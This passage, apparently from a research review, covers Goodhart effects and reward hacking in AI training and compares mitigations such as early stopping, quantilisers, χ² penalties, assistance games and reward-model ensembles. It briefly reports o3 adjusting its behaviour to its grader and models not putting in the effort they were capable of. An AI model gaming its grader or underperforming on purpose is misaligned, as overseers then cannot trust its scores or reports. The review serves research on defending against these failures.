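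Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because judges preferred the version produced with an added plea for effort 76.8% of the time. The outcome did matter when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Judges then preferred the models' work in only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this result may reflect that training more than a general drive to bring about preferred outcomes.

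### Selection without a goal

Best-of-n sampling uses a few lines of code to pick the highest-scoring of n responses. This process has no goal, yet true performance can still peak and then decline as n grows, as the previous section described. The results on proxy thresholds don't require a goal either, since they assume only that some process keeps the high scorers and discards the rest. These Goodhart effects can therefore occur whether or not AI systems have goals or utility functions.

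Those doubts apply more strongly to claims about extreme maximisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that every omitted feature falls to its minimum applies where the proxy is as high as possible, and Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem assumes the best policy for the proxy. Best-of-n can't reach that maximum, because it chooses only among responses the model already tends to write. A system that worked out what its grader rewards could deliberately construct a response that sampling would almost never produce. The late versions of o3 did adjust their behaviour to the grader, but favouring what the grader rewards more often is still far from finding the highest score it could give.

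## Which methods reduce the damage, and at what cost?

The worst damage comes from maximising a proxy, so the simplest remedy is to stop optimising sooner. Designers can also keep the system close to behaviour they already trust, make it treat the reward as uncertain, or change the reward during training.

### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop training if the designer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is. They use the angle between two rewards to measure how much the rewards disagree. Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and training is moving the policy at an angle φ to the proxy. If θ and φ add up to more than 90°, training is lowering at least one reward that could be the true one. The proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate, and the angles pass 90° when this fraction drops below sin θ, so the rule is to stop training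 at that point.

In the earlier example with two rooms, the proxy reward rises at its full rate until no waiting is left, then at half that rate. The two rewards are 60° apart, and half is less than sin 60° (about 0.87), so training stops when the rate drops. The true reward is 1.2 at that point, and further training would have lowered it to 1.0.

This rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' random environments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would keep rising. Suppose the proxy gives 2 for cleaning the kitchen and 3 for cleaning the hall, which is only 11° from the true reward. With the correct bound, the robot ends up always cleaning the hall and gets a true reward of 2. If the designer assumes an error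 of up to 20°, training stops when the robot cleans the hall 68% of the time, and it gets about 1.68.

Assuming too small an error is worse, because the true reward can then fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from a limited number of expert judgements.

Neth discusses a version that needs no such estimate, which he calls "chill optimization". People watch whether things are getting better or worse, and stop the optimisation if they get worse. But the harm may appear long after the optimisation that caused it, and true utility may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. The system must also let people switch it off.

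### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimisation, the quantiliser, while working at the research institute MIRI. The institute announced it in *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem is a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as recorded human behaviour. It ranks the actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm that the proxy overlooks is at most 1/q times as large. If one in 10,000 of human traders' strategies would crash the market, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks such a strategy at most 1% of the time. A maximiser always picks it if it is the most profitable. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit.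 An action can win only if it appears among the n samples, so best-of-100 makes no action more than 100 times as likely.

A smaller q raises the proxy score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose human actions average 10 on the proxy and do hidden harm that averages 1.

| Share of actions kept (q) | Average proxy score | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
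| 0.5 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 100 | −75 |

Taylor proved that no strategy achieves a higher proxy score than quantilization with the same limit on hidden harm. According to *When to use quantilization*, penalising unusual actions doesn't provide such a limit. A system that maximises the proxy score minus a penalty may still settle on one action, which may be the one with the hidden harm.

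The quantiliser's guarantee holds only if no action can be much better than its proxy score indicates. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Human behaviour might be acceptable on average only because a few actions with enormous hidden benefits make up for the rest, and a quantiliser might discard those actions.

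Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people performing them. In one, the proxy reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise this fell over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks, but they beat imitation only in the hopping task. In a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee is for an exact quantiliser, and Carey's neural networks only approximated one from 380 to 3,835 recordings. A participant in a discussion on the research group Forethought's newsletter calls how to train a quantiliser an open problem.

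Soft best-of-n, a related method, is easier to apply. It picks among the n candidates at random but favours those with higher scores, so one overrated candidate doesn't automatically win. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As n grew, ordinary best-of-n more often chose candidates with overoptimistic scores. The paper cites earlier work in which soft selection reduced reward hacking by language models.

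### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the usual KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the first average and 1,000 to the second.

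Penalizing χ² divergence closes the loophole that heavy-tailed errors open in a KL penalty. In the earlier example, the policy that produced extremely overrated outputs 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.15, but its χ² divergence is about 100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and let P be the rise in average proxy reward. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

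change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every reward function with correlation r to the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. Its change is

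r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

We can apply both formulas to Gans's three-answer example, where r was 0.88. The table shows the results converted back to units of true utility. A smaller t means more optimisation pressure.

| t | KL | χ² | Laidlaw's lower limit | Liu's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.78 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.9 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 23 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
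| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 49 | −0.37 | −0.34 |

The last column equals the actual change in true utility because, with only three answers, just two reward functions have the right average, spread and correlation, and the true one happens to be the worse of the two. A designer who knew both the proxy scores and the correlation could see the guarantee shrink and then turn negative.

To estimate the correlation, she would have to judge a sample of the starting policy's answers. The bad answer appears 2% of the time, so a sample of 50 misses it about 36% of the time. The other two answers alone have a correlation of exactly 1, so if the sample missed the bad answer, she would conclude that she needs no penalty.

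Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change for systems that act over many steps. They penalise differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its actions. In an insulin simulation, they rewarded a policy for saving money and judged it by the patient's health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' set-up. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, but a penalty on actions alone would be very small.

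The next table gives the true reward in their five tests, with higher numbers better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
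| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevents most of the damage. The χ² penalty clearly does better than the KL penalty for insulin and tomatoes, but not for the chatbot, where the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the usual variation between runs with a KL penalty (0.27). The chatbot's "true" reward was also only a larger reward model. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would struggle to find that strength.

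Staying close to the starting policy also rules out much better policies that behave differently. In the epidemic task, a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, far above any of the penalised ones.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's method in several environments. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of their method also identifies the weights that would do the most harm. But a correlation measured on the starting policy's behaviour gives no information about situations that policy never reaches, so the worst case there has no limit.

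### Treating the reward as uncertain

Laidlaw and colleagues mention another family of methods, which try to infer the true reward from the proxy and its context. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, the system treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. It looks for true rewards that would have led a sensible designer to write this proxy for the environment she had in mind.

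Suppose the engineer tested the cleaning robot's reward in an empty office. She would probably have written the same formula whether or not the owner cares about vases, so their absence from it is no evidence that they don't matter. In a home with a vase, the robot might treat a 20-point penalty for breaking it and no penalty as equally likely, which makes the average loss 10 points. Steering round the vase takes three seconds and loses 0.3 points, so the robot steers round it. If the office had been full of vases, their absence from the formula would have been evidence that they don't matter.

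Assistance games extend this idea to the whole interaction between a person and a robot. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Suppose the robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks first, lets her veto the plan, and she always decides correctly, the average rises to 6. If she decides wrongly 30% of the time, the average is 3. Once she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot expects to do better by not asking. A robot that is certain of the reward also has nothing to gain from asking.

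A system that is uncertain about its reward can still do best by pursuing only one candidate. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong describes a robot in a corridor that earns a point for each turn it spends at one end, but doesn't know which end. If it thinks the left end is slightly more likely, its best policy is to go left and stay there. A tiny difference in probability then makes the other candidate reward irrelevant, which looks like a Goodhart failure. But someone who favoured the right end would still want the robot to pick one end if they didn't know in advance which it would consider more likely.

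For example, suppose the corridor has three squares and the robot has 100 turns. If the robot walks back and forth, it earns about 25 points, because it spends half its turns in the middle and a quarter at each end. If it picks one end and stays there, it has an even chance of earning 100.

Armstrong concludes that an agent with the right uncertainty may correctly favour one candidate reward, but only under certain conditions:

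- The true reward is among the candidates, and the agent doesn't consider it unlikely merely because it is complicated.
- All the candidates use comparable scales. Otherwise, one with a 1% chance of being right can dominate because its numbers are 100 times as large.
- The candidates include any diminishing returns. If the corridor reward is the square root of the number of turns at the correct end, staying left earns about 5.1 on average, while spending half the time at each end earns about 7.0.

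Armstrong considers the first condition the hardest to ensure. If no candidate includes vases, the robot can confidently break one even when it is uncertain about everything else.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a practical way to represent uncertainty about a learned reward. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one scores too highly won't get an inflated score from the rest.

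In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. They trained five language models from scratch with different random starting points, then turned each into five reward models. They used the largest of these models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, and a bigger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the starting policy. The chosen summary scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model, and 90% for an ensemble built on all five. The more diverse ensemble helps most, but it requires repeating the expensive first stage of training for each language model.

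The reward models in an ensemble still had errors in common. After reinforcement learning against one ensemble, a chatbot wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models in an ensemble gave these changes high scores, so there was no disagreement to reveal the problem.

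*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports more encouraging results. When several reward models were combined by taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, there was no over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling. Under reinforcement learning, avoiding it also required a small KL penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), however, several language models judged another model's solutions to maths problems, and the model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judges' scores kept rising. The same happened with a single judge.

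Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding judges has limited value. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average score is only as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that above 2. Real panels of four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

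Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives a flattering answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have gained 3 points from each judge for its flattery. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a known correct answer.

In one test on school maths problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each question. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the questions, but choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average result for a single judge, and none of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat averaging them.

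*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score when a response has a high uncertainty estimate. The penalty can help only with errors that this estimate detects.

### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing which features the proxy includes as the world changes. At each stage, the designer finds the feature where a little extra budget would add the most true utility and the one where it would add the least. The proxy then covers only these two, and the system must hold all the others constant. If the paper's compactness condition is met, the process converges on the best possible state.

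Their website example starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. Extra budget raises a feature most when that feature is low. If the first proxy is revenue plus diversity, maximising it while the other two features stay fixed brings revenue and diversity to 5 each and raises true utility from 16 to 18. A second proxy, engagement plus well-being, does the same for the other pair and brings true utility to its optimum of 20. Maximising the original fixed proxy would have lowered true utility to 14.1.

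Neth objects that designers used a proxy because they lacked the measurements this requires. They left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, but they must then measure it, work out the value of increasing it, and hold it constant while the system changes something else. If they could do all that, they could reward true utility directly.

The objection is decisive against the full scheme but less so against occasional revision. A company might be unable to measure well-being every second but still able to survey its users twice a year. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes avoid failure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward, so that designers take measurements only when the results could change what the system should do next.

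### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | True reward doesn't fall | A correct limit on the proxy's error | 10–44% of the reward, on average, in tests |
| Quantiliser | Hidden harm at most 1/q times that of trusted behaviour | Trusted behaviour, and no large hidden benefits | Lower proxy scores; no gain over imitation in two of three tests |
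| χ² penalty | A lower limit on the change in true reward | The proxy's correlation with true reward | Excludes good but unfamiliar behaviour |
| Robust optimisation | The best worst case for a given correlation | The same correlation | More caution when the correlation is low |
| Inverse reward design, assistance games | Good decisions on average, if the system's beliefs are right | Candidates that include the true reward | Time spent asking and avoiding harmless things |
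| Ensembles | None against shared errors | Reward models with different errors | Training and running several models |
| Revising the proxy | Reaches the true optimum | Measurements of every feature and its importance | Repeated measurement |

Of these methods, ensembles have the most evidence from language models, but the models tested were small. Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the smallest version of PaLM 2, while Afrin and Shihab's maths test used a model with 360 million parameters. Afrin and Shihab say that nobody has established whether their results hold for models as large as today's leading ones. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the χ² penalty on a chatbot, where its advantage over KL was unclear, as described above. Researchers have tested the early-stopping rule and Carey's quantilisers only in small artificial environments and simulated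 tasks, where they could calculate the true reward and measure how much of it each method lost.
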